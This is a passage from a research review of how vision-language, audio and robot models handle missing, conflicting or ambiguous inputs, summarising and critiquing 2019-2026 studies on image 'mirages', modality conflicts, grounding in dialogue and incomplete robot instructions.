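Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation based on training. The examples that models learn from always include the right picture, so training never teaches a model what to do without one. They suppose that the model then behaves as if it averaged over the pictures that usually go with the question:

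p(answer | question, no picture) = Σ p(answer | question, picture) × p(picture | question)

The sum runs over all possible pictures, and the last term is the prior probability of each picture. If one kind of picture is much more likely than the others, the answer will roughly match that kind. This would explain the medical results, because people tend to photograph a mole when it looks suspicious, and medical image collections contain many images of diseases.

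Ahmed and colleagues also calculate how much a model gains in training by looking at the picture. Training penalises a model when it gives the right answer a low probability. The average penalty of the best model that ignores pictures exceeds that of the best model that uses them by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, Q is the question, V is the picture, and H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference on the right is how much the picture reduces that uncertainty. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training does little to make the model use the picture.

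Many test questions do contain strong clues to their answers. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six standard tests when they received no pictures. Some of this accuracy is luck, because most of the questions are multiple choice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9 per cent without pictures and 76.0 per cent with them. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so the text added about 23 points and the pictures another 28. Asadi and colleagues conclude that models' accuracy without pictures is always greater than the gain from adding them, but here that is true only if lucky guesses count.

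They also trained a small language model on the text of 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. Without access to any X-rays, it scored more than ten percentage points higher than radiologists on new questions from the same collection. They propose discarding any question that at least one of the models being compared can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three standard tests. It also removes questions that a model got right by luck, so scores on the rest are useful only for comparing those models with each other.

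GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when it treats a picture as present. They may be right, but the prompt also asked the model to explain its choice, which alone could have affected the answers.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their explanation by training ten models on questions paired with the right picture, a blank image, a wrong picture of the same kind or a wrong picture of a different kind. For the last three, the correct response was to say that the image was blank or did not show what the question asked about. The rate of mirages fell from between 45 and 88 per cent to between 3 and 18 per cent. Training on general refusals had no such effect, which supports the idea that the models lacked examples of missing or wrong pictures. Most of the remaining errors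 involved wrong pictures of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made one model wrongly decline between 3.5 and 25 per cent of questions with the right picture, across four training runs.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They wanted to know whether a model can ignore a picture it has received. The reply alone doesn't reveal this, so they compared the model's replies with and without the picture. They labelled the reply with the picture as mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model, when not given the picture, said it could not answer.

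They then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the model's internal activity while it had the picture. To stop the classifiers from relying on the topic, they used pairs of slightly reworded questions about the same picture that had received different labels. On questions about medical scans, accuracy was 75 per cent for Ovis and 72 per cent for Qwen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On two other sets of questions, accuracy was between 57 and 68 per cent. A classifier that used only the words of the replies did somewhat worse in each case, so the internal activity seems to contain a little more information than the text.

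Another classifier, which used the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture, reached up to 97 per cent. This score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers based the labels on how similar the two replies were, and most of the activity came from processing those replies. Similar replies would therefore lead to similar activity almost automatically.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model represents a picture that doesn't exist and answers from it. In the other, it answers from the wording of the question without representing a picture. They suspect that the first kind is more common with medical scans, because those questions contain few clues to the answer, and that this explains models' higher accuracy on those scans. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis by altering the supposed signal inside a model to see whether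 the mirages change, the way Song and colleagues altered the mark for a referent.

### A missing word and a missing picture

When a door drowns out part of a word and the robot sees a plate, it uses the picture to fill in the missing word. In a mirage, the model uses the text to make up for a missing picture. It answers without the evidence it needs, but it hasn't misread the instruction, because the user's meaning is clear. Requests for absent objects fall in between, because the model has a picture but the text leads it to add an object that isn't there, such as a frying pan. Researchers have also given such requests to robots, and a robot that makes this mistake can physically act on it.

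A mirage is also much less likely to be correct than fetching the plate or picking one of three computers, because a licence plate number that a model makes up will practically never match the real one. Under the rule for when to ask, a model should therefore point out a missing picture even if a mistake would do little harm. The user is also less likely to catch the error, because someone whose upload failed may not know that the model never received the photograph.

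In both cases, the model fills the gap with whatever usually goes with the rest of the input, and often doesn't say that it has done so. Drawing the model's attention to the gap can change its behaviour, as the results of the direct questions in RUMS and the instruction to guess in the mirage experiments suggest.

One remedy might not fix both problems. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 70.7 per cent of the missing images but only 15.7 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-5.2 had a similar gap. A developer could train a model to notice that a photograph is missing, and the model might still silently pick one of the three computers.

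## Experiments in which words, sound and picture disagree

The words, sound and picture usually agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them a model used. A model that reports barking in a video of a barking dog may have used the sound or only the picture. To find out, researchers either make two sources disagree and see which one the model follows, or remove a source and see whether the answer changes, as Asadi and colleagues did with pictures.

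### How models weigh a picture against a sentence

Perception researchers have long run conflict experiments on people. When sight and touch give slightly different measurements of an object, people settle on a value in between, closer to whichever sense is more reliable at that moment. For a picture and a sentence, the same rule would give the picture a weight of

w = (1/σ²ₚ) / (1/σ²ₚ + 1/σ²ₛ)

where σₚ and σₛ are the typical sizes of the errors made with the picture alone and with the sentence alone. If the picture's errors are half as large, it gets a weight of 0.8.

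*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested six open vision-language models against this rule. Each model saw a marker on a ruled line and read a sentence that gave a range for the marker's position. The researchers blurred the marker and widened the range in steps, and made the two sources disagree slightly. If the picture puts the marker at 0.60 and the middle of the stated range is 0.50, an answer of 0.53 means the picture had a weight of 0.3.

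All six models gave the picture more weight when the rule called for it, but they adjusted too little. On a scale where 1 matches the ideal adjustment, they scored between 0.11 (Phi-4-multimodal) and 0.82 (Qwen3-VL-32B). They also repeated the middle of the stated range in 39 to 78 per cent of their answers instead of blending the sources. An average weight of 0.3 on the picture can therefore mean that a model copied the sentence most of the time and read the picture the rest of the time.

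The comparison with people is indirect because Xie and Alanwar did not give people this task, and the human evidence they cite concerns the senses, not a picture and a sentence. In 39 per cent of the conflict trials, the marker also lay outside the stated range, so someone who noticed might reasonably discard one source instead of averaging the two.

The models relied less on words in a test with recoloured photographs, such as one of a purple banana. They named the colour in the picture 64 to 79 per cent of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered that share by 4 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the word suggests yellow. The word influenced five of the six models more as the researchers removed colour from the photographs, which fits the noisy-channel account.

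### When a robot policy ignores the words

Xie and Alanwar also tested two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks. Some tasks shared a single scene, so a policy could tell them apart only by the instruction. Others each had their own arrangement of objects, so a policy could identify the task from the arrangement. The researchers left each scene unchanged and replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there.

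In the shared scene, both policies carried out the new instruction 97 per cent of the time. In scenes whose arrangement revealed the usual task, OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed the new instruction and nearly always did the usual task instead. In those scenes, π0.5 followed the new instruction 28 per cent of the time, did the usual task 30 per cent of the time and completed neither 42 per cent of the time.

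So a model may weigh the sources it uses roughly by reliability but still ignore one that added nothing during training. On this account, people would still give such a source some weight if it was reliable, unless they inferred that it had a separate cause.

The researchers tried to confirm that redundancy was responsible by retraining a policy on the shared-scene tasks with a coloured square added to every picture to identify the task. This made the instruction redundant, but the policy still followed a conflicting instruction 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a policy trained without the squares. The retrained policy had not learned to use the squares, probably because it could already rely on the words. Redundancy alone therefore doesn't determine which source a policy ignores. The source it learns to use first also seems to matter.

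### Questions that need text, image and sound

*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 questions in English and Chinese, each with a text, an image and an audio clip. Five annotators checked that only one answer is correct given all three, and that at least two remain possible given any two. For example, a speaker's tone or a background noise in the audio may settle the answer.

The questions form 86 groups of two to eight variants. The variants in a group share a scene but differ in one of the sources, which changes the correct answer. Group accuracy is the share of groups in which a model answers every variant correctly. A model that always gives the most common reading of a scene will get some variants right but fail the group.

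The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, with people. All rows except the second include answer options.

| Input | Model, single questions | Model, groups | People, single questions | People, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image and sound | 90.4% | 71.2% | 95.1% | 91.6% |
| The same, without answer options | 18.4% | 4.6% | 88.4% | 79.2% |
| No image | 87.1% | 57.2% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
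| No sound | 82.9% | 51.8% | 68.3% | 60.7% |
| Text only | 85.7% | 42.6% | 41.8% | 18.2% |

Kang and colleagues take the model's drop from 90.4 to 71.2 per cent as a sign that it lacks a stable understanding of each scene, but randomly spread errors would produce roughly the same drop. A model that gets 90.4 per cent of questions right, with its errors spread at random, would get every variant right in about 68 per cent of average-sized groups. People did better than random errors would predict, which suggests that their mistakes were concentrated in a few difficult scenes, but their scores come from only 100 questions, enough for about 26 complete groups of average size.

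Given only the text, people scored 41.8 per cent and the model scored 85.7 per cent. Guessing between two equally likely options would be right half the time, so the model could often tell from the text which option was more likely. Kang and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer from the easiest source and then use the others to justify it. A model that does this with the text will get most of these questions right.

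The text may also reveal more than the annotators intended. When every variant in a group has the same text, question and options, a model without the image or sound should give the same answer each time and fail the group. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 42.6 per cent of the groups from text alone, so the wording or options must have differed between variants in many of them. The score is good evidence that the model guesses from text, but it also makes it less certain how many questions require all three sources.

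Removing the answer options lowered the model's performance the most. The options provide interpretations for the model to consider, but users who give incomplete instructions rarely list any. People still did well on the free answers, which two other models graded, so the difficulty of answering in one's own words can't explain most of the drop.

### Sounds that models infer from pictures

In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) took videos of falls, crashes and other accidents and either muted them or gave them the soundtrack of another video. They tested six omni-modal models on the altered and unaltered videos. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

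| Model | Sound present | Sound muted | Matching soundtrack | Swapped soundtrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3% | 2.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |

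Five of the six models described a fitting sound for more than 80 per cent of the silent clips. Their high scores on unaltered videos are therefore poor evidence that they used the audio, because a model that reported a noise whenever a video showed a crash would score just as well. Wen and colleagues report no human scores, but few people would have trouble noticing that a clip is silent.

Models make the same mistake when only part of the sound is missing. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, muted one instrument in videos of several musicians and asked models whether it could be heard. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered yes to 90.4 per cent of the 73 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.5 per cent, although the prompt included a statement that an instrument was muted. The correct answer was always no, so a general tendency to answer yes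 would also raise these rates.

The wording of a question can contribute too. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, used 300 videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. On questions about sounds that were absent, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 27.3 per cent of the time when the sound would have come from the wearer's actions, and 39.5 per cent when it would have come from the surroundings. Some questions presupposed the sound. When asked where the music was coming from in a video without music, another model, VideoLLaMA2, named the person's handbag, which was visible in the picture.

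### Whether the model registers the sound

A model may represent a sound internally and still leave it out of its answer. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the picture and sound in 500 videos, half of which had swapped soundtracks. Its descriptions of the sound scored 60 per cent for accuracy on the unaltered videos and 23 per cent on those with swapped soundtracks.

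The researchers then translated the model's internal representations of the audio into words, which captured the sounds with a score of 61.4 per cent. That score measures something slightly different from the accuracy of a description, so the gap between 61.4 and 23 isn't exact. When they stopped the later stages of the model from drawing on the picture while it wrote, its descriptions of swapped soundtracks improved. This is stronger evidence that the picture had been interfering with sound information the model already had.

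To measure how much each source matters, Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, paired clips that had the same question but different answers. For "Is there a cello sound?", they combined both images with both soundtracks and recorded how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other in each of the four combinations. The average change from swapping the images is the image effect, E_V, and the average change from swapping the soundtracks is the audio effect, E_A. The image's share of the total is

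|E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|)

For a question about sound, this share should be 0. It was close to one half in two families of models, so the image influenced the answer about as much as the sound did. For a question about the image, the share should be 1, but it was about 0.71 for two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, so the sound also affected their answers about the picture. Part of the models' problem is therefore that they mix sources when the question calls for only one.

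Speech can also contradict the picture. In *SVHalluc*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired some cooking videos with narration from other videos and asked models whether the speech described what was happening. Most open models scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, because they tended to say yes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.1 per cent. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 18.3 per cent of the swapped soundtracks in the accident videos. The cooking test may be easier because narration about noodles differs more from a video of frying meat than the sound of one crash differs from a video of another.

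### What contradictions leave out

The rates from these experiments don't indicate how often models mislead people in ordinary use, where the sound can usually be predicted from the picture. Natural recordings rarely contain conflicts between the two, so Ma and Lin had to create them by swapping images and soundtracks. If one video in a hundred were silent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on muted clips would affect fewer than 1 per cent of its answers about whether there was a sound.

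An incomplete instruction also differs from a contradictory one. If a user leaves out a word, the picture can't contradict it, and using the picture to fill the gap may be right. A model that copies a sentence when the picture disagrees might still fill a gap sensibly. Conflict experiments can reveal too strong a prior or too little attention to a source, but many of them require a single answer, so they can't show whether a model would ask a question if it could.

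### A garbled word and a picture

The most direct test of gap filling would be to obscure a word in a spoken request, show a model a related picture and check whether it supplies the word the speaker intended. No published experiment appears to have done this with a current omni-modal model, but researchers have done it with earlier systems built only to transcribe speech. *Analyzing Utility of Visual Context in Multimodal Speech Recognition Under Noisy Conditions* (2019) describes silencing colour words and nouns in recordings that came with images. *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020) adds a test with unrelated images to check whether the system relies on the image.

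Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Speech Recognition for Language-Guided Embodied Agents*, ran the experiment closest to the case of the robot and the half-heard "-ate". They used computer-generated speech for household instructions such as "Put the egg in the microwave" and replaced some words with noise. One speech recogniser received only the sound, while another also received the view of the room from the simulated robot that was to follow the instruction. When noise covered all the common nouns, the sound-only recogniser recovered 48.0 per cent of them in rooms used in training, and the one with pictures recovered 56.8 per cent. In unfamiliar rooms, the figures were 48.4 and 52.0 per cent.

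The picture therefore helped, though less in new surroundings. Without pictures, the recogniser could still guess nearly half of the nouns from the other words. Chang and colleagues counted how many words each system recovered, but not how often a wrong guess named something in view. The picture showed what the robot saw when it was ready for the next step, so it would often have included the object that the instruction named. The experiment did not deliberately pair a request for a crate with a view of a plate. The system also only transcribed speech, so it could not ask what the speaker meant.

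Two experiments from 2026 test whether newer models can fill in missing words, but neither gives the model a scene that the speaker is talking about. *Read My Lips* (2026) restores silenced speech from the speaker's lip movements and the surrounding words. *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?* (2026) hides printed words in images. In a diagram about business, the hidden word was "entrepreneur", and several models supplied words such as "innovation" or "experimentation", which suited the topic but were wrong.

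## Evidence from real user questions and recorded conversations

Most of the questions in the experiments so far were written by researchers or by models they prompted, so no user had a particular bus or frying pan in mind. A question that someone posted because they needed help does have an intended meaning, and the answer they accepted is evidence of what it was. Recorded conversations also include later turns, in which the speakers may notice a misunderstanding and correct it. However, researchers using these records can't control which object stands out in a picture, they seldom know what the speakers knew beforehand, and on a website they see only the people who chose to post.

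### Questions posted on Korean websites

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son et al., 2026) presents HAERAE-Vision, a set of 653 questions with pictures that people posted on nine Korean sites. The topics range from games and software to plants and household repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state what the user had left unsaid, and three people checked the rewrites against the pictures. Each question and its rewrite share a picture, so they form a paired test.

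One user who had taken down a hook asked, "How do I remove this?" about the part that was left. In the rewritten question, "this" becomes "the metal fitting left after detaching the white ceiling hook hanger".

To score the replies, Choi and colleagues had a model turn each human answer into a checklist of one to five items. Another model, GPT-5-Mini, then gave full, half or no credit for each item. The table shows the average share of credit earned. The English columns come from a smaller test with 100 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

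| Model | Korean, original | Korean, rewritten | English, original | English, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 44.4% | 47.6% |

Every model did better with the rewrites, and GPT-5-Nano doubled its Korean score. Choi and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from how users phrase their questions, not from what the models can do.

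### What the rewrites add

The question about the hook doesn't fit that conclusion well, because what the user wanted was already clear. The details that the rewrite adds (white, metal, on the ceiling) describe things in the picture, so the model no longer had to recognise the fitting itself.

Other rewrites add knowledge. One user posted a picture from a game and asked, "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" The rewrite names the game, Genshin Impact, and the quest where the dragons appear. A fellow player would probably have recognised both, so a model that failed on the original question may simply not have known the game.

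GPT-5.1's instructions encouraged such additions by requiring the rewritten question to be answerable without the picture and by letting the model look up names that the question or its accepted answer implied. A name taken from the answer could give away part of the solution. The gain of 8 to 22 points on the Korean questions therefore reflects both clearer intentions and help with recognizing what is in the picture and knowing the relevant facts. Choi and colleagues could have separated these effects by testing one set of rewrites that stated only what the user wanted and another that added only names.

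The same problem affects Choi and colleagues' test of web search. GPT-5 scored 55.6 per cent on the original questions with search and 57.6 per cent on the rewrites without it. They infer that search can't make up for what users leave unsaid. But GPT-5.1 could search the web while writing the rewrites, so the "without search" condition already included some search results.

How the questions were selected matters as much as how they were rewritten. Choi and colleagues started with 86,052 posts and kept 0.76 per cent of them. One filter removed every question that three earlier models had answered well, about seven in eight of those remaining at that stage. Because this filter removed most of the easy questions, GPT-5's result of 48.0 per cent is not an estimate of how often it can help real users.

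This filter may also have inflated the gain from rewriting. It kept questions that models had failed on in their original wording, and so favoured those where the wording mattered. In the English test, the same filter removed only about 5 per cent of the questions, and the gains were smaller. Choi and colleagues instead suggest that Korean questions assume more local knowledge, and both explanations may be right. For instance, models mistook orange bags beside a rural road for wasp traps, when they were sandbags for winter.

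Other filters removed the questions a model would be most likely to misread. Choi and colleagues discarded posts with several valid interpretations, and their annotators removed or reworded unclear ones. Some users had also prevented ambiguity by circling what they were asking about, which few laboratory questions allow.

The error analysis doesn't reliably show how often models misread the questions, because a vague reply can make it unclear which object the model took the question to be about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 5.2 per cent of the wrong or incomplete replies to the original questions as being about the wrong part of the picture. For the rewritten questions, the share rose to 16.6 per cent, although clearer wording should have made such errors rarer. In most of these cases, the reply to the original question had also been wrong or incomplete but had received a different label, usually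 for lacking required facts.

HAERAE-Vision also gives no credit for caution. A model that asked which game the dragons came from would earn no points, even though a person on the same forum might well have asked.

### Two people with different maps

The HCRC Map Task is a collection of 128 recorded conversations, published in 1991, in which researchers know what each speaker was looking at. One speaker, the giver, described a route marked on a map so that the other, the follower, could draw it on a second map. Neither could see the other's map, and the maps differed on purpose. Some landmarks were missing from one map, and some appeared twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's.

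In one conversation, the giver's map had two parked vans and the follower's had one. The giver told the follower to go to "the parked van", meaning the one missing from the follower's map. The follower agreed and headed for the other van. Anyone reading only the transcript up to that point would think the two understood each other.

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, had GPT-5 record from the transcripts what the speaker meant by each phrase that referred to a landmark, and what the listener took it to mean. Of the 13,077 phrases in the released data, the two people had the same landmark in mind for 72.1 per cent. Another 26.0 per cent were still unsettled, as when someone asks "Do you have a parked van?" and has yet to hear the answer. The two had settled on different landmarks for only 239 phrases (1.8 per cent). People thus rarely misunderstood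 each other for long, even with maps designed to confuse them. Unlike the participants in most reading experiments, they could ask each other questions.

A second paper, *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026), tested whether vision-language models could tell these cases apart. A model read the conversation with one phrase marked and had to say whether both people took it to mean the same landmark. The researchers varied what the model learned about the maps. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the five open models they tried.

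| Information about the maps | Model says they match | Correct when they match | Correct when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 51.8% |
| Giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 43.6% |
| List of landmark names | 67.5% | 75.6% | 53.3% |
| Names and differences in words | 71.6% | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.0% |
| Maps from another pair | 19.3% | 22.2% | 88.4% |

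Seeing the maps made the model much more likely to classify the speakers as understanding each other, and worse at detecting when they didn't. Written descriptions had nearly the same effect and blank images had the opposite effect, so the cause was the maps' content rather than the presence of images. Li and colleagues conclude that the model fails to distinguish what two people could both be talking about from what they have established as common ground.

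With maps, the model said yes 72.7 per cent of the time, which does not by itself show bias because 72.1 per cent of the cases were true matches. Without maps, it said yes too rarely. Its accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without maps to 73.7 per cent with them, but a model that always said yes would have scored 72.1 per cent. The better evidence of a problem is that, with maps, the model called nearly half of the mismatches a match.

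Most of that decline came from phrases that were still unsettled, where accuracy dropped from 69.1 to 52.3 per cent. Accuracy on true misunderstandings, like the one about the van, went from 47.3 to 45.6 per cent, a difference that could be chance. So the maps mainly led the model to treat a phrase as settled too early. The giver's map alone pushed the model further towards yes than both maps did, so it may have checked only whether a landmark with the right name existed, without comparing what the two people could see.

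Three of the other four models also said yes more often when they had the maps, but Qwen3-VL-4B's rate fell from 36.8 to 22.5 per cent. All five models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters. The test also treats GPT-5's labels as correct, and it measures how models judge other people's understanding, not how they act on instructions.

### How sure the model was

Li and colleagues also measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 60 of them are correct, the gap is 0.30. To cover a range of confidence levels, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps:

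calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here n is the number of answers, nᵦ is the number in group b, and the sum runs over all groups. In this study, confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, yes or no.

Giving Qwen3-VL-8B both maps lowered its calibration error from 0.263 to 0.094 where the speakers agreed, but raised it from 0.235 to 0.403 where they did not. Li and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that maps make the model infer agreement that isn't there.

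Even a perfectly calibrated model can show this split, so it proves less than it seems to. For example, a model that knows only that speakers agree 72 per cent of the time would always answer yes with 72 per cent confidence. Its overall calibration error would be zero, but its error would be 0.28 where the speakers agree, because it is always right there, and 0.72 where they don't, because it is always wrong. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the maps in fact lowered the overall error from 0.249 to 0.174.

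The model was still overconfident with both maps, averaging 91.2 per cent confidence but 73.7 per cent accuracy. A model that used such estimates to decide when to ask for clarification would ask too rarely, like the robot that was too sure of the plate.

### Listening in on other people's conversations

Like someone overhearing a conversation, a model that reads a transcript can't object or ask questions. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as overhearers on 80 unpublished conversations from 2001, which the models can't have seen in training. In each conversation, one student described ten pictures of dogs or baskets, and another picked them out from a set of 13. Each of the ten pairs went through the same baskets four times and the same dogs four times. By the second round, the students needed only about half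 as many words because they could build on descriptions they had already agreed on.

The students who picked the pictures always got all ten right. The three best models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46 and 77 per cent, depending on the round and the pictures. Human overhearers make a fairer comparison. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, people who listened from the start got about 80 per cent right in the first round and 90 per cent by the fourth, while people who joined in the third round got 68 to 73 per cent. That experiment used different pictures, however, and Wang and colleagues did not test human overhearers on the pictures they gave the models.

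Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't improve consistently as they read more rounds, which is true of most of them. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points a round when they started from the first round, a similar pace to the people in 1989. Part of the models' trouble was following a long transcript. When they received one description at a time, GPT-4o's first-round score rose by 16 points for dogs, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's rose by 13 for dogs and 17 for baskets.

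*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) found much faster learning in a similar game with 12 abstract shapes. The study gave four open models and several hundred people transcripts of the game. Without earlier rounds, the models did only slightly better than the 8 per cent expected from guessing, and much worse than people. With earlier rounds of the same game, they reached about 80 per cent. With earlier rounds from other players' games, they reached only 30 to 50 per cent, so they were learning what these particular players called each shape.

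The two studies' results may differ because the models in Tan and colleagues' study could learn the answers without using the shapes. They were told the correct letter after every description, and each shape kept its letter throughout, so a model could simply link a nickname to a letter. The human readers were told only whether they had been right. Wang and colleagues tried giving the correct answers and keeping the pictures in a fixed order, but never both together, and neither change helped.

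### Conversations with a model as partner

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, had people and GPT-5.2 play the basket game by text message in 356 conversations, with a person or the model in either role. Pairs of people improved from about 80 per cent correct in the first round to over 90 per cent in the fourth. When the model described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and dropped by about 15 points a round. The model introduced new descriptions for baskets the pair had already agreed on, and sometimes described them in the wrong order.

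In the opposite role, picking the baskets, GPT-5.2 checked its understanding far more than it needed to, although its instructions suggested confirming only when necessary. When two copies of the model played each other, the one picking usually repeated whole descriptions back, and in some sessions every turn ended with a question. Sometimes it picked the wrong basket even after the other copy had answered its question properly. A question helps only if the listener is uncertain and then uses the answer, so counting the model's questions would overstate how carefully it listened.

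Some people who received descriptions from the model asked for clarification at first and then gave up. In the puzzle experiment in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, people working with GPT-4.1 also began by asking for clarification, but over time they corrected less and accepted more. A lack of corrections from users is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood them.

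The set-up may partly explain the falling accuracy. Zeng and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning to make it answer quickly. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played together that way, accuracy fell from 92 to 77 per cent. With reasoning on, accuracy ended between 92 and 100 per cent, but each setting was tested in at most two games. A follow-up by Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, kept the pictures from earlier rounds in view, and pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 stayed accurate.

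Even then, the models didn't shorten their descriptions much on their own. GPT-5.5 pairs told to be informative but concise used an average of 710 words a round. When a different prompt explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions, they used about 76 per cent fewer words and still got 97.5 per cent right in the last round. When a shared history makes words unnecessary, people drop them without being told to, and a model working with people has to use that history to fill the gaps.

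### After the user objects

A wrong guess does less harm if the model corrects it as soon as the user objects. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which language models adopted a wrong reading of an incomplete request early and then struggled to recover.

*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) tested recovery from misunderstandings in a task with pictures. Its dataset, BlockWorld-Repairs, contains 795 short conversations in which online workers told a simulated robot which of ten unmarked blocks to move and where to put it. The robot pointed to a block or a place, sometimes the wrong one, and the worker corrected it. Linguists call this a third-position repair, because the correction comes in the third turn, after the instruction and the response that revealed the misunderstanding. Understanding a correction such as "The right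 one!" requires the two turns before it.

The researchers then had 22 people and three models take over the robot's part. The table shows how often they chose the correct block.

| | From the instruction alone | After a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5, trained on the task | 16% | 60% |
| Idefics2, trained on the task | 21% | 43% |

GPT-4o got better at choosing the right block after corrections, but it still did worse than people had done before any correction. It was better at placing the block. After a correction, it was off by 2.6 block widths on average, compared with 2.8 for people. The two open models, LLaVA and Idefics2, needed training to benefit from corrections. On a larger set of test items, untrained LLaVA's accuracy at choosing the block fell from 24 per cent after instructions to 13 per cent after corrections, and untrained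 Idefics2's fell from 18 per cent to zero.

The training method also affected accuracy. Developers usually train a model to predict every token of an example conversation, which here included the robot's wrong choice. When Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues counted only errors in the final answer during training, LLaVA's accuracy after corrections rose from 44 to 54 per cent and Idefics2's from 26 to 47 per cent.

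Models and people also found different items hard. On items where both human participants chose correctly, the models were right only 35 to 45 per cent of the time. The models beat people on the hardest items only because the researchers defined those as the items both people got wrong.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to recover from a scripted robot's mistakes rather than their own. The robot also made the right choice after every correction, however unclear, so the recordings can't show how a user would respond to a model that misread the correction too.

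## Robot trials with empty, meaningless or changed instructions

A robot is holding a bottle of water, and on the table are scissors, a plate, some bell peppers and a cup. Someone says "pour me some water" without saying where, though most people would pour it into the cup. *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system designed to fill such gaps.

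The system first transcribed the spoken request and sorted the words into a frame, which has one slot for each thing the verb needs. Here the frame was (pour, Theme: water, Destination: ?), with a question mark for the missing destination. The system then put each object the camera had detected into the empty slot and used a small language model to score the resulting sentences, such as "pour water to the cup". The score was the product of the model's probabilities for each word, given the words before it.

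The language model had learned from recipes and descriptions of cooking videos, so it gave common kitchen actions higher scores. In noisy-channel terms, the score is a prior over the things in view. Chen and colleagues reasoned that people leave out what is obvious to the listener, so the most probable completion is usually what they mean.

The researchers tested the method on 500 scenarios. Each had six candidates for the missing object, only one of which human raters had found plausible. The system chose that one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for random choice and 62 per cent for a method that counted how often words occur together. The system did best with "fill" (94 per cent) and worst with "dip" and "rub" (50 per cent each). They also demonstrated the method on a real robot.

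Chen and colleagues left out completions that raters found neither clearly plausible nor clearly implausible, so the test had no case in which a question would have been the best response. The system did record that something was missing, but it couldn't ask about it. It always took the highest-scoring candidate, and the researchers left dialogue for future work.

### Why a trained policy never learns to wait

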